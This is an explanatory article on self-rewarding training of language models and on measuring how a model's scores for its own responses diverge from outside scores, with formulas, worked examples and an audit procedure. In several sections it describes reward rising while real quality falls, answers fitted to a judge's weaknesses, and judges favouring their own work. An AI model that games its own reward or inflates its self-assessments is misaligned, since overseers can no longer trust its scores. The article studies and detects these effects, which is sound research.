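# How self-assigned and outside quality scores diverge over rounds of self-rewarding training

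## What happens in a self-rewarding loop, and which scores does it produce?

Self-rewarding training is a method for improving a language model without collecting new human feedback. The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them itself and trains on the scored responses, and the resulting model repeats the procedure. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) to get around a limit of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older practice, developers fit a separate reward model to human comparisons of responses, freeze it, and train the language model to score well on it. The frozen reward model cannot improve during training, but a language model that judges its own responses might become a better judge as it trains.

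A round (many papers say "iteration") is one cycle of generating responses, scoring them and training on the result. A self-score is the score that a model gives its own response and that serves as its training reward. An outside score is a rating of the same response that is not used in training and comes from a human, a different model or a check against a known answer.

The name "self-rewarding" is now also used for methods that produce no judged score. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward is the probability that the model assigns to a response. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a line of work that bases the reward on agreement among many sampled answers. *SIGMA* (2026) is closer to the original method, since the model judges its own response against one criterion at a time, yes or no, and the reward is the mean of those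 verdicts. The 2024 procedure is still used as a test case. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose it as one of two representative methods. They describe the record so far as mixed, with the same recipe improving models in some settings and ruining them in others.

### A model as judge

To use a language model as a judge, researchers give it a prompt containing a user's instruction, a response and a set of grading rules. The model writes a short justification that ends in a numerical score, which a script extracts. The same weights generate both responses and scores, so training that changes how the model writes can also change how it grades. The score varies between attempts because the model samples its words at random, so researchers usually average several scores.

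The grading rules of Yuan and colleagues form an additive five-point rubric. A response earns one point for being relevant, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth point goes to a direct, comprehensive and well-organised response written from the perspective of an AI assistant, and the fifth to one that fits the question perfectly, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous. No criterion asks outright whether the response is correct, and the judge sees no reference answer. (The prompt does tell the judge to draw on web search, which the model could not do.)

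The prompt's wording matters a good deal. With this rubric, an early version of the model ranked two responses in the same order as humans 65.1% of the time. With another five-point prompt, which described the same range of quality as a choice between five levels, the same model did so 26.6% of the time.

### From scores to preference pairs

The scores do not enter training as numbers. They serve to build preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises, averaged over all pairs, the loss

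$$
L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)
$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model before this training began. The difference of their logarithms, $d(y)$, measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of $y$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to the reference copy. The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser, each measured against the reference copy.

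DPO uses the self-scores only to determine which response in a pair is the winner, so it treats a pair scored 5 and 1 the same as a pair scored 4.33 and 4. At the first step, when the model and its reference copy are identical, the loss on either pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Later in training, pairs get different weights depending on how badly the model's current probabilities misorder them, regardless of the gap between their self-scores.

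A judge could therefore add half a point to every score without changing any training examples, as long as no score hit the top of the scale. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal model. The training of responses depends on the order of the self-scores within each prompt, while their average level can drift.

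### One round of Self-Rewarding

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, on two small sets of examples. The first held 3,200 human-written responses from Open Assistant, a dataset of assistant conversations with human rankings. The second held 1,630 examples of judging. To make these, the researchers had a model evaluate responses that humans had already ranked, and kept an evaluation only if its scores reproduced the human order. They also discarded some of the examples with a score of 4 because that score was so common. The procedure uses no human judgments of quality after this point. The fine-tuned model, which they call M1, then went through the following steps.

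1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts on the pattern of eight examples.
2. The current model samples four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model judges each response three times against the rubric. The average is the self-score.
4. The response with the highest self-score becomes the winner and the one with the lowest becomes the loser. If the two scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
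5. DPO on the pairs yields the next model, which returns to step 2.

If the four responses to a prompt have average scores of 4.33, 4, 4 and 3.67, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form the pair, and the other two are left out. Training M1 on the 3,964 pairs from the first pass produced M2, and training M2 on the 6,942 pairs from the second produced M3. The paper counts M1 as the first of its three iterations, so its final model had been through only two rounds of training on self-scores.

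Comparing a winning response with a losing one appears to be essential to the training. When the researchers instead fine-tuned on 11,254 responses with a perfect self-score of 5, without losing responses, they found no improvement. The loop also relied partly on an outside model. During DPO, the researchers saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compare its responses on 253 validation prompts with those of the previous copy to decide when to stop. Claude 2 supplied no training examples, but its comparisons helped select the model that each round passed on.

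### What Meta-Rewarding adds

After the initial fine-tuning, this loop trains the model only on responses, not on judgments, so the judge changes only because it shares its weights with the writer. A team at Meta, the University of California, Berkeley and New York University suspected that gains would soon stall if the judge did not improve too, or that the model would overfit to the judge's errors. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes their remedy, training the judge on its own judgments.

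The team used a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and first fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the earlier work. They ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. For every prompt, the model wrote seven responses and judged each one eleven times, which made about 385,000 judgments per round. A response's self-score was the average of its valid judgments. In most rounds, the team paired the shortest response among those with scores near the top, as the winner, with the longest among those near the bottom, as the loser, so the winner did not always have the highest self-score.

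The same model also acts as a meta-judge, which produces the judge's training data. For each prompt, the procedure picks the response whose eleven scores vary most. The meta-judge compares the judgments of that response in pairs and picks the one in each pair that applies the rubric more accurately. It compares each pair in both orders because models tend to favour an item for its position, and a weighting corrects for the remaining position bias. Eleven judgments form up to 55 pairs, so one response can require up to 110 comparisons.

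The team uses these results to compute an Elo score for every judgment. In chess, where Elo scores originated, the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The team treats judgments as the players and fits the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most likely. The judgment with the highest Elo score becomes the winner of a preference pair and the one with the lowest becomes the loser, but the team drops pairs in which the winning judgment is too long. The team then uses DPO to train the model on pairs of judgments and pairs of responses together.

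This means the level of the scores can influence training. Each judgment is a text that ends in a score. If the meta-judge tends to pick the judgment with the higher score, DPO trains the model to give higher scores, whatever the response deserves. The team observed this tendency. They also found a position bias that they could not remove, which they say held back further progress in round 3. Only rounds 1 and 2 include judge training, while rounds 3 and 4 use only pairs of responses.

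### The scores from outside the loop

Both papers take their main outside score from AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of how well a model follows instructions. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the tested model and a baseline model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to the same fixed set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline would score 50% against itself.

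The judge in AlpacaEval favours long responses. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length between the two responses and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. With the same two prompts, the baseline's length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

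Yuan and colleagues report the raw win rate, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives both versions. Only Yuan and colleagues also report human ratings of the new responses. Three of the paper's authors compared each model's responses to 50 instructions with a baseline's, without knowing which was which, and a majority vote decided each comparison.

| Score | Who gives it | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding | Use in training |
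|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-score, 0 to 5 | The model, on its own responses | Mean of 3 judgments | Mean of up to 11 judgments | Selects response pairs |
| Meta-judge verdict | The model, on its own judgments | None | Rounds 1 and 2 | Selects judgment pairs |
| Validation comparison | Claude 2 | During DPO | None reported | Helps decide when to stop |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | A judge based on GPT-4 | Raw | Raw and length-controlled | None |
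| Human rating | Three annotators | 50 instructions | None for new responses | None |

The self-score is a grade out of five on the training prompts, while the win rate is a percentage measured against a fixed opponent on different prompts, so subtracting one raw score from the other doesn't give a meaningful result.

### Why a rising self-score is ambiguous

Suppose a model's mean self-score rises from 4.0 to 4.4 over two rounds. The responses may have improved, in which case humans and independent judges should also rate them higher.

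The judge may instead have become more lenient, meaning that it scores responses too high regardless of who wrote them. If leniency grows from round to round, the newest judge will give higher scores than earlier judges did to the same old responses. Judge training can cause this directly, and DPO on responses can cause it as a side effect.

The responses may also have come to fit the judge's weaknesses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small models on school mathematics, using their own verdicts as the reward, and then had a frozen copy of the original judge grade the wrong answers. The frozen judge accepted a larger share of them after training than before. Because the judge was the same both times, the increase must have come from changes in the answers. It did not appear when Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the known solution.

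The remaining cause is self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own responses higher, relative to outside scores, than other models' responses. Zhu and colleagues count it among the known biases of model judges. A constant self-preference would raise every round's score by the same amount, so it can explain a rise in scores across rounds only if it grows. It could grow, for instance, if training makes the responses more typical of the model that grades them.

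All four can operate together, since one DPO update changes both the writer and the judge. To measure the effect of this coupling, Zhu and colleagues corrupted some of the self-assigned labels of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model until 72.1% agreed with GPT-5's verdicts. They then continued training from the same first round, either letting the model keep judging itself or using a frozen judge. By round 3, answer quality as rated by GPT-5 had fallen by a further 12.8 points with self-judging and by 0.1 with the frozen judge. The reward may keep rising during such a decline. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, cites a run that used the model's majority answer as the reward. The reward kept rising while its accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps.

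## How is the gap between a model's own scores and outside scores measured?

The score gap is the mean self-score minus the mean outside score on the same responses, once both are on one scale. Let $S_a(b)$ be the mean score that the judge from round $a$ gives to the responses from round $b$, and let $O(b)$ be the mean outside score of those responses. The gap in round $t$ and its growth since the previous round are then

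$$
G_t = S_t(t) - O(t), \qquad \Delta G_t = G_t - G_{t-1}
$$

A constant gap may only mean that one rater scores more generously than the other. A growing gap means that self-scores have risen relative to outside scores, but that alone doesn't mean the responses got worse. If the mean self-score rises from 4.0 to 4.5 and the mean outside score from 3.5 to 3.8, the gap grows by 0.2 although the outside raters also find the new responses better. Interpreting the gap therefore requires the outside scores as well.

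The mean self-score and the mean outside score must cover the same responses, preferably every response the model sampled. The training loop picks winners by their self-scores, and this selection alone inflates the winners' average self-score.

### Mean bias and distance skewness

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, proposed two statistics for comparing a model's scores for its own outputs with outside scores. They mostly studied self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its output without any training, but the same statistics work for self-rewarding. Mean bias is

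$$
\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\big)
$$

where $\theta_i$ is the outside score of response $i$ and $\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]$ is the score that the model would give it on average over repeated judgments. This is the score gap under another name. In the translation experiments of Xu and colleagues, scores run from −25 to 0, with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. A translation that the model scores 0 and a human scores −11 adds a difference of 11 to the sum.

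Differences in opposite directions can cancel in this average. Distance skewness measures how asymmetrically the differences lie around zero:

$$
\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{A}{B}, \qquad A = \sum_i \sum_j |d_i - d_j|, \qquad B = \sum_i \sum_j |d_i + d_j|
$$

Each $d_i$ is the difference for one response, and both sums run over all ordered pairs, including each difference paired with itself. The numerator $A$ adds up the distances between the differences. The denominator $B$ does the same after reversing the sign of one member of each pair. If the differences are symmetric around zero, $A$ and $B$ are equal and the skewness is 0. If every difference is the same non-zero number, $A$ is 0 and the skewness is 1.

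In an invented example, a judge overrates four responses by 0.5 each and underrates a fifth by 2. The mean bias is $(4 \times 0.5 - 2)/5 = 0$. Only the eight ordered pairs that match an overrated response with the underrated one contribute to the numerator, at 2.5 each, for a total of 20. The denominator is $16 \times 1 + 8 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 4 = 32$. The skewness is therefore $1 - 20/32 = 0.375$, although the score gap is zero. Looking only at the gap would miss that the judge overrates most of the responses.

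A high skewness does not necessarily harm training, though. A judge that adds exactly half a point to every score has the maximum skewness of 1 but does not change the training pairs. Both statistics also use only the model's own responses. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) argue in *Play Favorites* that this kind of comparison can make a generally lenient judge look like one that favours its own work.

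### Putting two raters on one scale

Subtracting one score from the other makes sense only if a point means the same on both scales. Xu and colleagues could not afford human ratings for every translation, so for most of them they used BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human reference. BLEURT scores run roughly from 0 to 1. Mapping them linearly onto the human scale of −25 to 0 would turn 0.8 into −5, but humans do not typically give −5 to translations with a BLEURT score of 0.8.

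They used quantile mapping instead, which matches scores by their rank within each distribution:

1. Collect scores from both raters on a separate calibration set. Xu and colleagues used 28,125 translations that had both a human score and a BLEURT score.
2. Sort each rater's scores separately and work out what share of them lies at or below each value.
3. Link values with the same share. If 70% of BLEURT scores lie at or below some value, its counterpart is the human score with 70% of human scores at or below it.
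4. Interpolate between the linked values and convert new BLEURT scores with the resulting curve.

The conversion keeps the order of the BLEURT scores and changes only their spacing.

Linear conversion between scales can make a gap seem to grow when the raters actually agree. Suppose a set of responses rises from 70 to 74 on an outside rater's 100-point scale, while its self-score rises from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5. Linear conversion turns the outside scores into 3.5 and 3.7, so the gap appears to grow by 0.2. Suppose also that, on the calibration set, 70 and 4.0 are both at the 50th percentile for their raters, and 74 and 4.4 are both at the 65th. Quantile mapping then converts 70 to 4.0 and 74 to 4.4, which leaves no gap before or after the rise.

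The curve must stay fixed throughout training, because fitting a new one to each round's self-scores and outside scores would force the two distributions to coincide and erase the gap. Calibrating on the model's own first-round responses sets the first gap to about zero by construction, so only later growth in the gap is informative. The method also sorts the two sets of scores separately, ignoring which scores belong to the same response. It would produce an equally smooth curve for two raters who disagreed about every response, so a researcher should also check their rank correlation. If the scores are so coarse that half of the calibration responses have a self-score of exactly 5, the curve cannot distinguish between those responses.

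### Splitting the growth between judge and responses

The judge and the responses change together, so researchers can separate their effects by saving the old judge and having both the old and new judges score the old and new responses. The numbers in this table are invented. The last row is a control set of unchanged responses from another model.

| Responses | Old judge | New judge | Outside score |
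|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| New | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Control set | 3.5 | 3.9 | not needed here |

The gap was $3.8 - 3.6 = 0.2$ in the old round and is $4.6 - 3.7 = 0.9$ in the new one, so it has grown by 0.7. Adding and subtracting the old judge's score for the new responses splits this growth into two parts:

$$
\Delta G = \underbrace{S_{\text{new}}(\text{new}) - S_{\text{old}}(\text{new})}_{\text{judge drift}} + \underbrace{\big[S_{\text{old}}(\text{new}) - S_{\text{old}}(\text{old})\big] - \big[O(\text{new}) - O(\text{old})\big]}_{\text{gain with the frozen judge beyond the outside gain}}
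$$

Judge drift, the change in scores for unchanged responses, is $4.6 - 4.1 = 0.5$. The frozen old judge scores the new responses 0.3 higher than the old ones, but the outside raters score them only 0.1 higher. The extra 0.2 could mean that the responses have come to fit the judge's weaknesses, or that they have improved in a way the outside raters overlook. A different kind of outside score, such as answer checks, would help distinguish these explanations.

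The same table can also be split by measuring the judge's drift on the old responses, which gives $4.4 - 3.8 = 0.6$. With the new judge held fixed, the responses gain 0.2, or 0.1 beyond their outside gain. The 0.6 and 0.1 also add up to 0.7. The two splits differ because the new judge scores old and new responses closer together than the old judge does, which can happen when its scores crowd towards the top of the scale. Reporting both splits, or their averages of 0.55 and 0.15, avoids favouring one order of subtraction.

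Training once with the changing judge and once with a frozen one shows what self-judging does to a model, but it does not isolate the judge's scoring, since each judge will have trained a different model. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, includes a test of this sort. To avoid this problem when comparing the model's own judgments with those of GPT-5.4, the researchers replayed one run's judge calls with the other judge.

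### Separating leniency from self-preference

Judge drift of 0.5 on the model's own responses may come from the judge becoming more lenient in general or favouring the model's own work more. The control set helps to separate the two. Its responses stay fixed, so any change in their scores must come from the judge. Another model wrote them, so the change cannot come from self-preference. In the example, their mean score rises from 3.5 to 3.9, so general leniency accounts for 0.4 of the drift and the other 0.1 is specific to the model's own work. The remaining 0.2 of the total growth of 0.7 comes from the change in the responses.

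This subtraction requires no outside scores for the control set, because its responses, and therefore their quality, stay the same. But the control responses should be close in quality to the model's own. Suppose the old judge agrees exactly with the outside raters, and the new judge gives 2.5 points plus half the outside score. A response the raters score at 2 then gets 3.5 from the new judge, a rise of 1.5 points, while one they score at 4 gets 4.5, a rise of only 0.5. If the control responses were weaker than the model's own, their larger drift would hide growing self-preference. If they were stronger, their smaller drift would make self-preference seem to have grown when it hadn't.

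Spiliopoulou and colleagues handle such differences with a regression. They predict the score that judge $j$ gives to a response from the response's outside score $S$:

$$
\tilde S = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda\,[\text{family}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon
$$

The term $\delta_j$ measures how lenient the judge is with everyone, and the slope $\beta_j$ measures how much its scores rise with the outside scores. $[\text{own}]$ is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the bonus for its own work. Similarly, $[\text{family}]$ is 1 if the response came from another model in the judge's family, such as a smaller Claude model when Claude is the judge, and $\lambda$ is that family's bonus. The equation also includes a common constant $\alpha$, an adjustment $\eta_d$ for each rating criterion and an error term $\varepsilon$. With a slope of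 0.8, an own-work bonus of 0.25 and the other terms at zero, a response with an outside score of 0.5 gets 0.65 from the judge if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted this regression to 5,364 responses from nine models, each rated by three trained annotators. They found a positive bonus for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a negative one for Llama 3 8B, especially when it scored the faithfulness of its own summaries. The effects were small in absolute terms, but the models' scores were so close that two leading models differed by only 0.02, which was about the size of the bias.

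GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, so the control responses for a self-rewarding run should come from a different family from the judge's. Responses from earlier rounds come from models closely related to the judge. If the judge favours those too, subtracting the drift in their scores would count part of the self-preference as leniency.

Researchers could fit the regression to each round's judge on the same responses. A rise in $\delta_j$ with a steady slope would then indicate growing leniency, and a rise in $\gamma_j$ would indicate growing self-preference. But the estimate depends on how well the outside scores capture quality. If human raters miss a real advantage of the model's responses and the judge's scores reflect it, the regression counts the difference as self-preference. The same happens if the judge favors long responses more than human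 raters do and the model writes long ones.

### The DBG score

Some judges compare two responses instead of grading each one. Such a judge may give its own responses a high win rate because it favors them or because they are well written. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore subtract the win rate a reference panel gives those responses from the win rate the judge gives them. They call the result the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge.

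Their model of the judge is simple. Let $q$ be the true difference in quality between the judge's own response and its rival, and let $b$ be the bonus that the judge gives its own. The judge prefers its own response with probability $\sigma(q + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, while an unbiased judge would do so with probability $\sigma(q)$. Averaged over prompts,

$$
\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(q + b) - \sigma(q)\big]
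$$

Each judge sees every pair of responses in both orders, and the response with the higher average probability wins. Three models from outside the tested families, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, form the gold panel. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its responses with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's 54.5% of the time. The DBG score is the difference, −2.2 points, so Qwen's win rate of more than half was not evidence of self-preference. On 100 other comparisons, the panel gave one model a win rate of 66% and human annotators gave it 63%, although they agreed on only 74 of the individual verdicts. The DBG score uses only the average, where these disagreements largely cancelled out, but they might not cancel out for another pair of models.

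The size of the DBG score depends on the opponent's quality. A bonus of $b = 0.5$ raises the win probability from 50% to about 62% when the two responses are equally good, but only from 95.3% to 97.1% when the model's own response is far better, at $q = 3$. A model that improved over several rounds while facing the same opponent would therefore show a falling DBG score even if its self-preference stayed the same. To avoid this, the opponent should remain close to the model in quality.

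A larger problem is that the formula doesn't distinguish self-preference from poor judging. A judge that picks at random gives its own responses a win rate of 50%. If the gold panel gives them 10%, the DBG score is 40 points even though the judge has no self-preference. Something like this seems to have happened with the smallest model that Chen and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which had a DBG score of 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

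Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran this experiment and three others with a control for judging ability. In comparisons that the judge's own response should have lost, they replaced it with another model's response that should also have lost to the same rival. Self-preference can explain only how much more the judge favors its own losing response than the other model's. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had voted for its own losing responses with an average probability of 49.8%, close to chance. The probability was nearly the same for other models' losing responses, with a difference of −0.2 points. Across all the experiments, judging errors of this kind accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

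The effect did not disappear in every case. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still favoured its own losing responses by 11.9 points on the AlpacaEval instructions, down from 22.3% before correction. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used answer keys instead of a panel and still found part of the effect in some large models. Roytburg and colleagues matched responses only by whether they lost, so one losing response may be much worse than another. Across all judges, though, the substitute responses came from models with win rates similar to the judge's own.

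If a model becomes a worse judge over the rounds of self-rewarding training, its errors will make it appear to favour itself more whenever its responses are weaker than its opponent's. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) guard against this by first testing the judge on 100 easy pairs of responses, which two reference judges rated at least 2.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The judge must pick the better response in at least 80 of them. They then measure self-preference only on pairs whose reference scores differ by 0.25 points or less. They take the rate at which the judge picks its own response and subtract a baseline from comparisons between other models' responses, which removes the effect of general tastes in style.

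### Answer Rank Bias

Another way to correct for quality is to hold the response fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen to answer 620 clinical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, without seeing who had written them. For question $q$, let $r_{kqj}$ be the rank that judge $k$ gives to the answer by model $j$, with 1 as the best. Answer Rank Bias for a panel of $J$ judges is

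$$
D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}
$$

If the seven other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2. Scoring all answers leniently does not affect this number, since it leaves the ranking unchanged.

On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.26. Ansari and colleagues also compared scores in the same way, subtracting the outside judges' mean score for an answer from its author's score. The two comparisons sometimes pointed in opposite directions:

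| Judge | Rank bias, in places | Score bias, out of 5 | Comparisons won by its own answer, in its own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen when a judge scores all answers strictly but its own less strictly. In a self-rewarding run, such a judge would produce a negative score gap even while favouring its own style. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own answers below most of the others, so its win rate suggests that it underrates itself, but the other judges ranked those answers even lower.

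This measure limits how much bias a model can show when outsiders already rank its answers near the top, because those answers have little room to rise. Claude Opus 5's answers had a mean rank of 1.89 over all eight judges, which together with its bias of 0.97 implies a mean of about 2.0 among the outsiders. Its bias was almost as large as it could be, so its smaller bias does not make it a fairer judge than GPT-5.6 Sol. The same limit would apply to a model whose answers rose through the list over several rounds. A noisy judge also tends to push weak answers up towards the middle of the list. This could explain part of the small positive bias of the Qwen models, but not that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which moved its answers from the middle of the list to near the top.

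The outside judges also wrote answers that were being ranked. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, the other seven move down by an average of a seventh of a place. If all eight judges favour their own answers equally, this inflates the measured bias by a factor of 8/7, so a measured 1.22 places corresponds to about 1.07 places of actual favour. Judges that wrote none of the answers would avoid the problem. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their comparison with physicians' ratings, so they cannot yet tell how often a model was right about its own answer and the panel was wrong.

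### A procedure for an audit

Most of what an audit needs is easy to save during training but difficult to reconstruct afterwards. An audit that combines these measures could run as follows.

1. Before training, set aside several hundred prompts on which the loop will never train. Collect responses to them from a model of another family, similar in quality to the model under study, as the control set. Fix the judging prompt, the sampling settings and the number of judgments per response.
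2. After every round, save the model's weights, which later serve as a frozen judge. Have the model respond to the fixed prompts, and save every response and the full text of every judgment, including those without a valid score. If judgments more often fail to produce a score, the average of the valid ones can shift for that reason alone.
3. When the last round is over, mix the responses from all rounds and give them to the outside raters in random order, without saying which round they come from. Human raters can also grow stricter or more lenient over time, and rating each round as it finishes would mix their drift with the model's.
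4. Use raters with no part in the training. Claude 2 would not qualify in the original Self-Rewarding experiment, since it helped to decide when to stop. Humans should rate at least a sample. As *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out, a panel of several model judges averages out their individual errors but not the biases they share.
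5. Put the outside scores on the scale of the self-scores with a single conversion, fitted on the control set with the first judge's scores, and use it for every round.
6. Have every saved judge score the responses from every round and the control set. With four saved models, 400 prompts, one response per prompt and three judgments each, this takes $4 \times 5 \times 400 \times 3 = 24{,}000$ judgments, far fewer than a single round of Meta-Rewarding.
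7. Calculate the gap, its growth and the parts of the split separately for each prompt, then average over prompts and give a confidence interval.

The last step counts each prompt as one observation because judgments of responses to the same prompt are not independent. Three judgments of one response are all affected by that response's peculiarities, and several responses to a hard question tend to be poor together. Counting each judgment as a separate observation would make the interval too narrow. Ansari and colleagues likewise average the eight judges' values within each question and compute the interval across questions. An alternative is the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random with replacement and recalculates the result, repeats this about a thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

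The number of prompts determines which parts of the split can be measured. In the invented example, suppose there are 400 prompts and the change per prompt has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The standard error is $1.2/\sqrt{400} = 0.06$, so the 95% interval extends about 0.12 points to either side. Growth of 0.7 points would be easy to detect. With the same standard deviation, the 0.1 points of drift specific to the model's own work would have an interval from −0.02 to 0.22, so the audit could not exclude zero. A 90% chance of detecting an effect that small would require about 1,500 prompts. These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Another training run from the same starting model might drift differently, and measuring that variation would require repeated runs.

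Results should report the level of the scores separately from their ranking. The level includes the score gap, its growth and the split. For the ranking, researchers can report Answer Rank Bias and ranking accuracy, which is how often the judge orders two responses as the outside rater does. They should compare responses to the same prompt, since DPO learns only from those comparisons. Scores can drift upward without changing the ranking or the training pairs. The ranking can also get worse while the level stays the same, which is easier to overlook. For example, if the mean self-score and the mean outside score both stay at 3.8 while ranking accuracy falls from 70% to 55%, the gap is zero in both rounds, but the judge now disagrees with the outside rater on 45% of pairs.

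## Why does choosing responses by self-score inflate the score even without training?

When a judge makes errors, the response with the highest score tends to be one that the judge overrated. For example, a model might give self-scores of 3.0, 3.3, 3.6 and 4.1 to four responses that are each worth 3.5 points out of 5. The errors cancel on average, because the mean self-score is also 3.5. But if only the highest-scoring response is kept, the recorded score is 4.1, which is 0.6 too high. This inflation occurs without any training, even though the judge is neither lenient on average nor biased toward its own work.

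Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) describe it as a general risk of picking the best of several candidates, such as medical treatments, and then trusting the measurement used to make the choice.

### The size of the effect

Let the self-score of a response be $s = q + e$, where $q$ is its quality and $e$ is the judge's error. Suppose that among the responses to one prompt, quality and error are independent and normally distributed, quality with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_q^2$, and error with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The score then has variance $\sigma_s^2 = \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2$.

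1. The highest of $k$ scores lies on average $\sigma_s m_k$ above the mean, where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution.
2. For a response with a known score, the expected error is a fixed share of the distance between that score and the mean: $\mathbb{E}[e \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_s^2}(s - \mu)$.
3. Putting the expected top score into this formula gives the expected error of the chosen response. The same steps give its expected gain in quality.

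$$
\mathbb{E}[e_{\text{chosen}}] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_s}\, m_k, \qquad \mathbb{E}[q_{\text{chosen}}] - \mu = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_s}\, m_k
$$

The value of $m_k$ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 2.07 for 32. If quality and error both have variance 1, the expected error of the chosen response is 0.73 for $k = 4$ and 1.46 for $k = 32$. Its expected quality exceeds the average by the same amounts, so choosing by self-score finds better responses, but half of the apparent gain is error. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the quality, four fifths of the apparent gain is error.

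The inflation grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that $m_k$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln k}$ and is only about 3.2 with 1,000 candidates.

General leniency adds to this inflation without changing which response is chosen, as does any error that shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally. The score gap for the chosen responses is therefore the average error over all responses plus the selection term above.

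Some of a judge's errors vary randomly each time it scores a response, while others recur every time. Averaging several judgments reduces only the random errors. If the judge makes only random errors, with a variance of 1, averaging three judgments, as Yuan and colleagues did, lowers the expected error in the score of the highest-scoring of four responses from 0.73 to about 0.30. A bias toward long responses, however, affects all three judgments alike. Researchers can separate the two kinds of error by having the judge score the chosen response again. The new score doesn't contain the old random error, so the average drop from the first score to the second measures the random part of the inflation.

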